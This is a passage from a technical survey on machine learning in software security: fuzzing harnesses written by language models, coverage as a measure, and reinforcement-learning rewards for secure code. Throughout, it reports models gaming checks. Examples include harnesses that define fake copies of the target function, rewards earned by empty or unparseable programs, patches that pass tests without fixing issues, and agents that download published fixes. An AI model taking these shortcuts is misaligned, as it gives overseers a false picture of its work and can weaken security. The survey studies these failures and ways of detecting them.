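Systems that detect malicious software or attacks on a network also learn from labelled examples. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In one of their case studies, harmless Android apps came mostly from Google's app store and malicious ones mostly from other stores, so a detector could do well by recognising the store. In another, a simple statistical rule detected network attacks at least as well as a group of neural networks.

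Malware detection is only partly comparable to vulnerability detection. Ristea and colleagues note that vulnerabilities are generally mistakes, while malware comes from people with hostile intent. Malware writers can therefore look for a detector's shortcuts and use them to avoid detection, whereas programmers who introduce a vulnerability by mistake aren't trying to hide it.

### Findings that a program can confirm

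Low scores on labelled functions don't show that AI systems can't find vulnerabilities. GPT-4o did little better than random guessing in Weissberg and colleagues' test, but it was given one function at a time and could not run anything. In DARPA's competition, systems worked on whole projects and could confirm a suspected flaw with an input that triggered it. After the final, DARPA announced that the teams had found 18 real vulnerabilities in addition to the planted ones. The systems also relied heavily on conventional tools such as fuzzers, so the results aren't due to language models alone.

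The bypasses that P2Patch's AI attacker found in 2026 are more recent evidence, since each one had to work when the system ran it. The attacker started from a description of the flaw, which is easier than searching an unfamiliar program without one, but noticing a superficial resemblance to vulnerable code would not have been enough to produce a working bypass.

Labelled benchmarks therefore test different abilities from the ones these agents use. A detector that reads a function must give an answer even if the evidence is elsewhere in the project, whereas an agent can look for that evidence, try an input, and drop the suspected vulnerability if the input has no effect. Good results on a labelled benchmark would be equally weak evidence that a model could investigate code this way.

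## Fuzzing harnesses that raise coverage without testing

A fuzzer can confirm a flaw by triggering it, but only if its harness tests the library properly. A bad harness can leave a vulnerability untested or report one that doesn't exist, and the usual checks on compilation, crashes and coverage can miss both faults.

### How coverage is counted

Suppose a library has this function, which reads a name from a file. The first byte gives the name's length, and the documentation tells callers to supply an eight-byte buffer.

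```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *data, size_t size, char *name) {
    if (size == 0) return -1;        // nothing to read
    size_t n = data[0];              // length of the name
    if (n > size - 1) return -1;     // fewer bytes than promised
    memcpy(name, data + 1, n);
    name[n] = 0;
    return 0;
}
```

The function never compares the length with the size of the buffer. A short harness is enough to find this flaw:

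```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[8];
    read_name(data, size, name);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this harness repeatedly with different bytes. Any input of nine or more bytes that starts with the value 8 makes the code write one byte too many, and AddressSanitizer stops the program.

To measure coverage, the compiler adds counters to the program, and a tool reads them after the fuzzer's saved inputs have run. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each condition, so `read_name`, with two conditions, has four branches. The input made of the byte 2 followed by "hi" runs every line but takes only two of the four branches. Each line or branch counts once, however many inputs reach it.

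The next harness scores 100% on both measures and can't find the flaw:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[8];
    read_name((const uint8_t *)"", 0, name);
    read_name((const uint8_t *)"\x05hi", 3, name);
    read_name((const uint8_t *)"\x02hi", 3, name);
    return 0;
}
```

The first call passes an empty file, the second passes a file that declares five characters but contains two, and the third passes a valid file. Together they execute all four branches. The harness ignores the fuzzer's input, so every run is the same.

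This harness's coverage reaches its final value on the first run and never grows, so a check that requires growth during fuzzing would reject it. But adding one call that passes the fuzzer's input to some harmless function would satisfy that check too.

### Documented faults and possible ones

Researchers have documented most of the ways a harness can fail to test. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited harnesses that open-source projects already use. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses that language models wrote.

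| Fault | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The fuzzer's input never reaches the library | A harness for the text library HarfBuzz read the pointer variable instead of the data it pointed to | Documented by Sheng and colleagues |
| Calls break the library's rules | A harness for the graphics library cairo called two PDF-only functions on an image | Documented by Sheng and colleagues |
| Only error paths run | After those two calls, cairo's painting function returned at once | Documented by Sheng and colleagues |
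| The harness replaces the function under test | A model wrote its own function with the target's name | Documented by Yang and colleagues |
| The harness causes the crash | Between 5% and 10% of generated harnesses crashed through their own faults | Documented by Yang and colleagues |
| Fixed arguments produce high coverage | The second harness above | Possible |
| The harness swallows real failures | A harness that catches every error and returns normally | Possible |

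The HarfBuzz and cairo faults lowered coverage, so someone who knew what coverage to expect could have noticed them. Correcting one character in the HarfBuzz harness raised its line coverage 29-fold, and removing the two cairo calls raised coverage by 14%.

Failures that a harness hides would be hard to recognise. In *No Harness, No Problem*, Sherman and Nagy explain that the geometry library GEOS catches many errors itself, including memory corruption, and passes them to a handler that the caller supplies. Some generated harnesses crashed because they had no handler, and adding one that simply exits stopped the crashes. Sherman and Nagy count these crashes as false alarms because GEOS callers are supposed to supply a handler, but in another library the same few lines could hide a real flaw.

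### What OSS-Fuzz-Gen measures

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. In August 2023, Google reported that this fuzzing covered only about 30% of a project's code on average, and that harnesses written by a language model had raised coverage by 1.5 to 31 percentage points in sample projects. The largest gain was in the XML parser tinyxml2, where line coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Another harness rediscovered a known vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, in code that fuzzing had not reached before.

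This work grew into OSS-Fuzz-Gen. At first the model only drafted a harness and fixed compilation errors. People still had to fix the harness's runtime errors and find the cause of each crash. Google (2024) reports that by January 2024 the generated harnesses were reliably improving coverage across 160 projects, though many other projects still had no working harness.

OSS-Fuzz-Gen scores a harness on four measures, and each leaves something out.

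| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Does it compile? | Whether it calls the library at all; a harness that tests a made-up function also compiles |
| Does it crash? | Whether the fault is in the library or the harness |
| How much code does it cover? | Whether the inputs could expose a flaw in the lines that ran |
| How many lines does it reach that existing harnesses don't? | Whether a real program could reach those lines with such data |

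The last measure is the most useful because a harness scores nothing for repeating what existing harnesses already do. However, it also scores nothing for more thorough testing of code they already cover, and a flaw can go unnoticed for years in lines that fuzzers run every day.

*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works now. It picks functions that existing harnesses hardly cover. One AI agent writes a harness, and others study the resulting coverage and crashes and suggest changes. This repeats until the system finds what looks like a real bug, coverage stops rising, or a set number of rounds has passed.

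### Crashes that no real program could cause

The functions with the least coverage are often deep inside a program, where they receive data that other code has already checked. In LibRaw, a library for reading camera files, the function `crxDecodePlane` expects a finished image object and doesn't check it. A generated harness passed it a block of up to 2,048 random bytes instead. The function treated the bytes as an image object, followed parts of them as memory addresses, and crashed. If every real caller supplies a proper object, this crash can't happen in practice.

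The first harness for `read_name` could produce a false alarm in the same way. If the documentation had required a 256-byte buffer, which fits the longest possible name, the harness would still crash, but only because its own buffer was too small.

Amusuo and colleagues ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, with ten attempts at each. It produced 5,080 crashes, and its crash-analysis agent attributed 3,583 of them (71%) to the harness.

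They then added an agent that works out the rules for calling each function properly and passes them to the other agents. For `crxDecodePlane`, the rules included calling LibRaw's own setup function first. In a subset of the harnesses, the share that followed every rule rose from 38.9% to 63.1%. But across all the functions, the number of crashes fell by only 4.8%, to 4,835, and the harness still caused 70% of them.

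A review of 20 remaining crashes helps explain why. Twelve started in other functions that the harness called, and four started deeper in the program than the rules extended. In three cases the rules were incomplete. The last crash occurred because the coverage agent had suggested a change that broke a rule. This one case shows that trying to raise coverage can make a harness less correct.

A second new agent checks whether a crash could happen when the program runs normally. It rejected 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes (61%) that the earlier analysis had blamed on the library. This saves maintainers a lot of work, but some of the rejected crashes may be real bugs. When the researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses, they considered only half reliable. In another test, the agent assessed 200 crashes three times each and gave the same verdict all three times for only 68% of them.

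Even a well-argued rejection can depend on which program calls the function. One crash came from a function in the data library FlatBuffers that reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has at least two bytes. The agent rejected the crash because the project's own command-line tool checks the buffer first. Another program that skipped this check would still crash.

### Harnesses that test a function of their own

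Yang and colleagues asked four models to write harnesses for 85 functions in C projects, with three attempts at each. To pass, a harness had to compile, call the target function, run for 60 seconds without crashing and increase coverage. Some models passed by defining a function in the harness with the same name as the target and calling that instead of the library's function.

The researchers then added a check that rejects any harness containing such a definition. The table shows the results when the models received little information about the project.

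| Model | Passed without the new check | Of these, fake | Genuine without the check | Genuine with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56 | 10 | 46 | 49 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57 | 13 | 44 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61 | 24 | 37 | 42 |

DeepSeek had the highest pass rate and the fewest genuine harnesses. The new check removed fake harnesses, and for three of the models it also increased the number of genuine ones, because a model whose fake failed had to keep trying.

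Giving the models header files and examples of how other code uses the function reduced the fakes to none for Claude and five for GPT-5-Mini. DeepSeek still produced 23, so missing information doesn't explain all the fakes.

The check searches only for the target's name, so it would miss other functions that a model invents. In a harness for the DNS server BIND, a model invented a helper, `create_buffer_mock`, to prepare the input, although the library already has a function for this. That harness didn't compile, but one with a different invented helper might.

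### Whether the fuzzer reaches the target

A harness can contain a real call to the target function and still never execute it, for example because an earlier step always fails. Total coverage may not reveal this, because it includes set-up and clean-up code. Yang and colleagues therefore measured coverage only inside the target, resetting the counters each time the function started and reading them when it returned.

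They used this measure in a one-hour test of harnesses from several systems, including their own, HarnessAgent, which gives the model tools for searching the project's code. With HarnessAgent, 75.0% of the harnesses reached the target and increased its coverage, and 12.5% never reached it. For the best earlier system, the figures were 69.2% and 18.4%. The remaining harnesses either crashed or reached the target without covering anything new inside it. The researchers traced the crashes to the harnesses.

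When Yang and colleagues used HarnessAgent on 11 libraries, it produced 1,854 harnesses that passed its checks. These led to 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 43 false alarms.

### Faults in production harnesses

Sheng and colleagues argue that fuzzing harnesses now compile and cover some code so easily that doing so no longer counts as a test of their quality. Their system, QuartetFuzz, applies four principles instead.

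1. **Logic correctness:** the harness has no bugs of its own, such as memory leaks or data left over from the previous input.
2. **API protocol compliance:** it calls the library's functions in a valid order, with valid arguments, and cleans up afterwards.
3. **Security boundary respect:** it uses the library's public functions and doesn't bypass their checks by calling internal ones.
4. **Entry point adequacy:** the function it calls leads to the code that needs testing, including operations that could corrupt memory.

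The formal definition of the first principle involves replaying the library calls that the harness makes for each input, with the same arguments, in a fresh process. If none of these replays causes a fault, running the whole harness must not cause one either. The third principle requires that any crash also be possible through public functions alone.

No program can decide these properties in general, so QuartetFuzz approximates them. It uses 16 narrower checks for the first two principles, and some of these checks rely on a language model's judgement. An agent also reads each finished harness, looks for likely weak points and writes inputs to attack them. A debugger then shows whether the target function ran, while sanitizers report crashes and leaks.

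In a test on 100 functions, QuartetFuzz produced 96 working harnesses with these attacks and 84 without them. The 12 additional failures compiled and ran but never reached the target. Average line coverage fell only from 17.7% to 16.9%, which a reader could easily dismiss.

The researchers also audited 586 harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. Experienced developers had written them, and Google had been running them for years. The researchers applied only the first two principles, because a library's own developers may have good reasons to call internal functions. They found 53 violations (9% of the harnesses) in 28 projects. Maintainers confirmed 45 and merged fixes for 35.

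Of the merged repairs, 14 stopped false crashes and the other 21 raised coverage. A harness for the image-processing library OpenCV reached almost 11 times as much code after its repair. An OpenSSL harness had been calling functions in the wrong order. Correcting the order exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's DES cipher code for more than 25 years.

Human-written harnesses have these faults too, so a generated harness with one isn't necessarily worse. The true rate among the 586 could be higher than 9%, because the audit counts only the faults an AI agent noticed.

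The audit can't show how often a fault inflates coverage, because Sheng and colleagues submitted a repair only if it covered at least as much code as the original harness. If five attempts fell short, the agent dropped the case as a false alarm. A harness that gained coverage by misusing the library might well lose some of it when repaired, so this rule could have excluded such harnesses.

QuartetFuzz also wrote 115 new harnesses for 23 projects, which produced 81 crashes. It attributed 44 of the crashes to faults in its own harnesses and repaired those harnesses, so more than half of the crashes were false alarms even with all the checks. Including the 14 cases from the audit, this spared maintainers 58 false alarms. The researchers reported the other 37 crashes as bugs, along with 5 found later with better starting inputs for the fuzzer.

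Maintainers rejected 2 of these 42 reports (4.8%), confirmed or fixed 29, and had not yet answered 11. Among the 31 answered reports, the rejection rate was 6.5%.

False reports also make maintainers less willing to accept help. When the researchers contacted 50 projects about AI-generated harnesses, 58% never replied. Among those that did, the main concern was the many false reports they had received from earlier tools.

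### Whether coverage predicts bugs

Coverage is a popular measure partly because bugs are rare. If no fuzzer finds a bug in a program, counting bugs can't distinguish a good fuzzer from a useless one. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested how well coverage works as a substitute for counting bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each combination.

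Coverage and the number of bugs found had a very strong correlation. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage and ranking them by bugs gave noticeably different lists. The researchers compared the lists using Spearman's rank correlation,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of fuzzers and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical lists give 1, and unrelated lists give about 0. The result was 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours. With ten fuzzers, 0.49 means that a fuzzer's positions in the two lists typically differ by about three places. The strong overall correlation doesn't contradict this, because fuzzers with similar coverage can easily change places.

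Fuzzers also keep finding bugs after coverage has nearly stopped rising. In an earlier study that Böhme and colleagues cite, more than half the bugs were found in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

*In Bugs We Trust*, a later paper by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme (2026), gives a different explanation for the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the rankings by bugs were themselves unreliable. They repeatedly divided the programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers by bugs found on each half, and compared the two rankings. In the data from the 2022 study, the rankings of the two halves agreed only weakly. A ranking by coverage on one half predicted the ranking by bugs on the other half better than a ranking by bugs did.

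Noise in bug counts limits how closely any measure can match a ranking based on them. Suppose fuzzers are ranked by the bugs they find in two separate sets of programs, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.3. If their errors are independent, even a perfect measure of the fuzzers' true ability would correlate with either ranking at only about √0.3, or 0.55. The moderate agreement found in 2022 is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than it first seemed. On Magma, a set of test programs designed for counting bugs, coverage predicted the ranking about as well as another bug count did, but no better.

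Both studies support using coverage to compare fuzzers. They are much weaker evidence for using it to compare harnesses, because every fuzzer used the same harnesses and could raise coverage only by finding better inputs. Someone writing a harness can also raise coverage by adding calls, and neither study tested whether coverage gained that way helps find more bugs.

### Comparing coverage between inputs

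Sherman and Nagy compared harnesses from their generator, OGHarn, with those from an older one, Hopper, on the same 20 C libraries. Neither generator uses a language model. Hopper covered more code in 13 of the 19 libraries where both worked, but it found only 10 real bugs, while OGHarn found 41, all confirmed by the libraries' developers. Hopper also raised 54 false alarms, while OGHarn raised none. Invalid data or arguments caused 45 of the false alarms.

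OGHarn also uses coverage, but to check whether a harness is correct. It builds each harness one call at a time and tries every version on a few sample files, some valid and some damaged. A version must compile, run without crashing, and cover more code with valid files than with damaged ones. At least one valid file must also give different coverage from the others.

The comparison works because a library usually rejects a damaged file early. If damaged and valid files produce the same coverage, the harness probably isn't passing them to the library properly. The harness that called `read_name` with three fixed inputs would fail this check even if its total coverage were high, because its coverage is the same for every file.

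This check's contribution varies by library. It accounted for 92% of the changes OGHarn discarded for zlib, a compression library, but under 2% for PCRE2, which matches text patterns, because nearly all of the bad changes for PCRE2 failed to compile.

Passing the comparison doesn't guarantee a useful test. Sherman and Nagy examined 38 of 1,452 harnesses that had crashed often or stopped gaining coverage. They concluded that none misused its library, but some tested very little. One called a function in the database library SQLite to get the file name of a database that didn't exist, so the function returned early every time.

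### Coverage as a reward

Some generators keep changing a harness until its coverage rises. *CKGFuzzer* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tries new combinations of library functions until the harness reaches new code or uses up its budget. It achieved 8.73% more coverage on average than earlier systems and found 11 real bugs, but Sheng and colleagues report that 84.4% of its 199 crashes came from misusing the library. These figures don't show that selecting for coverage caused the misuse, since other generators have high false alarm rates too.

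CKGFuzzer uses coverage to select harnesses but doesn't train the model on the result. Xu and colleagues also mention CovRL-Fuzz, which uses coverage feedback to guide a language model as it changes test inputs. That model writes inputs for an existing harness, so it can't raise coverage by adding calls with fixed arguments.

None of these studies shows a model deliberately gaming coverage. The closest cases are the fake functions in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which passed checks that included coverage. The researchers describe the functions as a way of bypassing those checks. But a model only trying to fix a missing-function error could write the same code, and the counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

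## Training runs that use security checks as the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes a harness, whereas selecting a harness for its coverage does not. By the policy-gradient argument, this training can favour whichever way of passing is already easiest for the model, so it matters which output earns a given reward most easily.

| Reward | Example | Cheapest way to earn it |
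|---|---|---|
| A static analyser, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it, finds nothing | SecureCodeRL | Write very little code, or code the analyser can't read |
| A language model judges the code safe | SecCoderX | Leave out whatever could be vulnerable |
| The patch resembles the developers' patch | SecRepair | Return the vulnerable function almost unchanged |
| The crash is gone and the tests pass | Kumushi's acceptance check | Block the recorded input or delete the feature |
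| The label is right | Vulnerability detectors | Guess |

These shortcuts follow from how each reward works. Published training runs rarely record how often a model takes them.

Similarity to the developers' fix is the least demanding reward. If developers fix a 60-line function by changing three lines, the vulnerable function already shares 95% of its lines with the fixed version. Masud and colleagues list SecRepair and a related system, PairCode, as examples of this mismatch between similarity and security. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes the difficulty of finding a reliable reward as one of the main obstacles to training repair models, partly because one vulnerability can have many valid fixes.

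Using crash replay with tests as the reward would at least involve running the code. None of the vulnerability-repair systems in Masud and colleagues' survey trains on this reward, but the check is common inside repair agents. Wang and colleagues' agent, Kumushi, runs it after each edit, returns any failure to the model and stops at the first patch that passes. A developer could turn the same check into a reward, but degenerate patches that pass it would receive the full reward.

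### SecCoderX and the empty program

The most carefully documented design is SecCoderX, which Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. It trains models to write new code without vulnerabilities. The researchers turned known vulnerable functions into 24,000 programming tasks, each likely to lead a model to write code with a particular weakness. The model being trained writes a program for the task, and a judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, checks whether the program has that weakness.

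A judge like this always accepts an empty program, as Wu and colleagues point out. Unit tests would catch the problem, but writing them for so many tasks would cost too much. The researchers instead compare each answer with the one the model gave to the same task before training. The combined reward is

*r* = *F* + *S* + *L* + *S* × *L* × (1 + *A*).

*F* is 1 if the answer is formatted as code, and *S* is 2 if the judge labels it safe; otherwise each is 0. *L* compares the answer's line count with that of the earlier one. It is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. *A* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two programs' syntax trees, which record the structure of code, match when names are ignored.

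The table shows the scores that several new answers would get if the earlier answer were the five-line function with the eight-byte buffer from Meta's example. The values of *A* are assumed.

| Answer | *F* | *S* | *L* | *A* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same vulnerable function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds a one-line length check | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Keeps only three of the five lines | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
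| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Deletes only the copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |

If the reward had only the format and safety terms, the empty answer and the real fix would both score 3. The full reward separates them by more than 10 points. It also scores the three-line answer below the original vulnerable function, so truncating the program lowers the reward.

Deleting only the copy still gets the same reward as adding the length check. Removing one line of five is within the limit and leaves the rest of the structure intact. The judge would correctly find no overflow, although the function no longer works. It might also miss that this deletion can leak leftover memory, because the system specifies which weakness to look for.

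Oddly, the formula also increases the penalty as similarity rises when *L* is negative. An answer that keeps two of the five lines, with *A* at 0.3, would earn −4.2, which is less than an empty answer would earn.

Lost functionality was a concern because some earlier training methods had raised the share of safe answers while reducing functionality. On CyberSecEval, a set of security-sensitive programming tasks, ProSec raised one model's share of safe answers from 61.5% to 69.3%, but its functionality score fell from 54.3% to 25.7%. SecCoderX reached 69.4% safe answers with a functionality score of 56.5%. A language model assigned those functionality scores. On CWEval, which runs unit tests, SecCoderX raised the share of safe answers from 33.6% to 38.7%, but functionality fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

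Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. The combined score in this table weights each safe answer by how well it works.

| Training reward | Safe answers | Functionality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| Without the judge | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without the length term | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
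| Without the syntax-tree term | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |

Dropping the length term lowered safety and barely changed functionality, possibly because the syntax-tree term still favoured complete programs. If the model had started writing empty programs, safety would have risen and functionality would have collapsed. Dropping the syntax-tree term produced a mild version of that pattern, with slightly more safe answers and less functionality. The combined score rose by half a point, too little to interpret without repeated runs.

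### How much the judge can tell apart

A reward that prevents truncation still depends on the judge's accuracy. On functions from PrimeVul, the cleaned dataset described earlier, the judge flagged 80.7% of the vulnerable ones, but only 50.3% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. If vulnerable and safe functions were equally common in this test, the judge must also have flagged about 80% of the safe ones. It would then accept about 20% of safe functions and 19% of vulnerable ones, so a model trained on its verdicts would learn almost nothing about which code is safe.

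The same calculation gives a much better result on R2Vul, a dataset that Wu and colleagues also used to train the judge, where it would accept 73% of safe functions and 29% of vulnerable ones. Programs written for short tasks may also be easier to judge than functions from large projects. The gains on CyberSecEval and CWEval suggest that the judge supplied a useful signal during training, but a model could still learn which kinds of vulnerable code the judge tends to accept.

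### An analyser with nothing to find

A static analyser is more predictable than a language model, but its checks can be even easier to pass. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a small model on programming exercises with a reward of 0.6 times a functionality score plus 0.4 times a security score. The security score starts at 1 and falls if Bandit, an analyser for Python, finds risky code. The functionality score gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1 for passing the tests.

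| Program | Functionality | Security | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Prints "0" and stops | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Passes every test, but with the worst Bandit score | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Passes every test with no findings | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A one-line program that prints "0" therefore earns more than a correct program with serious findings. Masud and colleagues warn against weighted sums because a good score on one part can offset failure on another. They recommend counting the other rewards only once the code works.

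In the evaluation, Bandit reported no security issues in any program from the four versions of the model, each tested on 20 exercises. Bandit has to parse a program before it can look for insecure patterns, and one version produced valid syntax only 15% of the time, so most of that version's clean results came from programs Bandit could not examine. The best version produced valid syntax for 60% of the exercises and passed at least one test on only one of the 20.

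The models that Sijwali and Saha compared beforehand show the same effect on a larger scale.

| Model | No security findings | Passes all tests | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 7.6% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 14.3% | 83.4% |

The model that wrote the fewest working programs has the best security results. These figures don't show that training taught a model to evade the analyser. Every program in the later evaluation got the full security score, so that experiment can't show whether the security reward has any effect.

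### Rewards for individual tokens

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more specific feedback. A larger "teacher" model reads each program and marks the tokens (the short pieces of text a language model writes one at a time) that implement a protection, such as a bounds check. Each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, it sets a penalty based on their number and severity, and the system divides that penalty equally among all the program's tokens. A separate reward model adds its own score.

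The easiest way to raise this reward is to add more checks, whether or not the program needs them. The bonuses have no upper limit, but the penalty for a given set of flaws stays the same however long the program is. Suppose each marked token adds 0.1 to the reward and a certain vulnerability subtracts 2. Twenty-one marked tokens would then outweigh the vulnerability, even if none of them protects against it.

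The published tests give some reassurance because CWEval runs the programs and checks both functionality and security. On its C and C++ tasks, the share of programs that passed both checks rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would make this a gain of about five tasks. Part of the gain came from earlier training on worked examples, which alone raised the share to 32.7%. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which lacked token-level rewards, the share ended at 26.9%, one task below the untrained model, although the model's score on a separate security benchmark rose from 75.9% to 84.5%.

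### Gaming measured on security tasks

Documented cases of models gaming the reward while training on a security task are hard to find. The clearest examples come from two research groups and concern vulnerability detection rather than patches or fuzzing harnesses.

*Graph Is the Verifier* gives an actual rate. Its detector can look up callers, called functions and data flows before it answers. The researchers trained one version with a reward only for the right label and another with the fuller reward described earlier, then tested both on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions.

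| Training | Pairs right | Both functions called vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the label only | 27.7% | 31.7% |
| Reward for label, evidence and type | 37.8% | 19.0% |

The label-only detector was barely better than the same model before reinforcement learning, which got 26.4% of pairs right. The researchers conclude that it had learned to guess instead of investigating, since a lucky guess earned the same reward as a well-supported answer. But a detector that investigates and fails to recognise the fix would also call both functions vulnerable, so that behaviour doesn't prove it was guessing.

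Li and colleagues found the opposite bias in the experiments that led to their detector VULPO, where a reward for naming the right type of weakness taught the model to call every function safe. They saw nearly the same collapse in their other study of detection rewards, described earlier. Both studies trained versions of the same small model, so their results are closely related evidence.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* describes monitoring for gaming in a much larger run. Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the run's training tasks, and the published gaming rate covers the whole run.

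### What coding environments would reward

For repairs, the best evidence on how easily a model could game the reward comes from general coding tasks. Rajan audited two collections of these tasks, SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked version of the SWE-bench benchmark) and R2E-Gym (a set of environments for training coding agents).

The SWE-bench part of the audit covered 49 tasks from the Python projects Astropy and Django. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests that a fix had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and asked it for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches that the model was reasonably confident in, then compared each passing patch with the developers' fix on 6 to 12 further inputs. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the developers'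 fix on at least one of those inputs.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the excerpt of the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, put the rate for Sonnet 4 at 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable had accepted only the developers' fix. The remaining figures still include harmless differences. Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found a clear hack in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). In R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable.

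Extra tests that a model writes to block the hacks can reject correct fixes. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of the 105 generated tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the developers' own fix. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and others checked for the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Using such tests in a reward would penalise correct repairs. Rajan reports that OpenAI found a similar fault in existing tests, which rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks.

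Having another model review the new tests was not enough. In one run, the reviewing model reported that the tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan had more success by keeping a test only if the developers' fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches found in one set of training data.

### Wrong repairs that earned a reward

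A model may solve a hackable task properly and learn nothing bad from it, so Rajan also examined patches that models had written while trying to solve the tasks. The first row of this table is a reminder of the training data described earlier.

| Source of passing patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
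| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, top five models | 1,344 | 12 (0.9%) |

These rates are far below the attack rates. Models made the final judgements, and the methods differed between collections, so the table can't show which collection is cleanest. The last two figures are probably too low, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only after several reviews agreed.

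Although the tasks were general, a few of the wrong repairs weakened security. One patch to an OAuth login server removed its checks for an encrypted connection and a valid signature. Another made a cookie available to every subdomain of a website even when the developer had turned that option off. Both patches had passed their tests and were in data that developers had used to train coding models.

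Rajan didn't train a model on these environments, so the audit doesn't show how much harm such examples do. In an earlier experiment with incomplete tests on short exercises, Zhang found almost no effect on held-out performance, but those exercises offered few opportunities to damage security.

### Agents that fetched the published fix

During early training of the MiMo models, Xiaomi's team saw agents find published fixes in ways other than installing a newer release. An agent asked to repair a misleading error message in Astropy downloaded the current version of the file from GitHub. Another, working on the plotting library Matplotlib, copied the latest source code and read the repaired file. A third found the original change through the discussion of a Django bug. The results passed the tests because the fixes were genuine.

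The team responded in several ways.

1. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples in which it recognises such a shortcut and returns to the assigned task.
2. They removed build logs, leftover patches, caches and later project history from the environments, and restricted network access.
3. They had a dedicated "hack agent" search for remaining leaks, fixed what it found, and repeated this until it could no longer succeed in any environment.
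4. During training, they continued to audit the agents' work. If a grading model confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer, its reward became zero.

The last step changes the learning signal for every attempt in the group. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 patches passed, and each of those 4 received a signal of +0.75. If one of them turns out to be a downloaded fix, the group's average reward falls from 0.25 to 0.1875. That patch's signal drops to −0.1875, and the signal for each of the other three rises to +0.8125.

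With these measures in place, the share of attempts with confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both MiMo models. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 2% rate would mean about 500 hacks per step. The rate leaves out any hacks that the monitoring missed, and it doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

The grading model also compared the quality of patches that had passed. In a separate experiment without this grading, models under pressure to pass tests increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. With the grading, they tended to write smaller, more precise patches. The report gives no rates for these behaviors, but relaxed validation is especially concerning in security work because many vulnerabilities come from missing input checks.

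### Repairing the check during training

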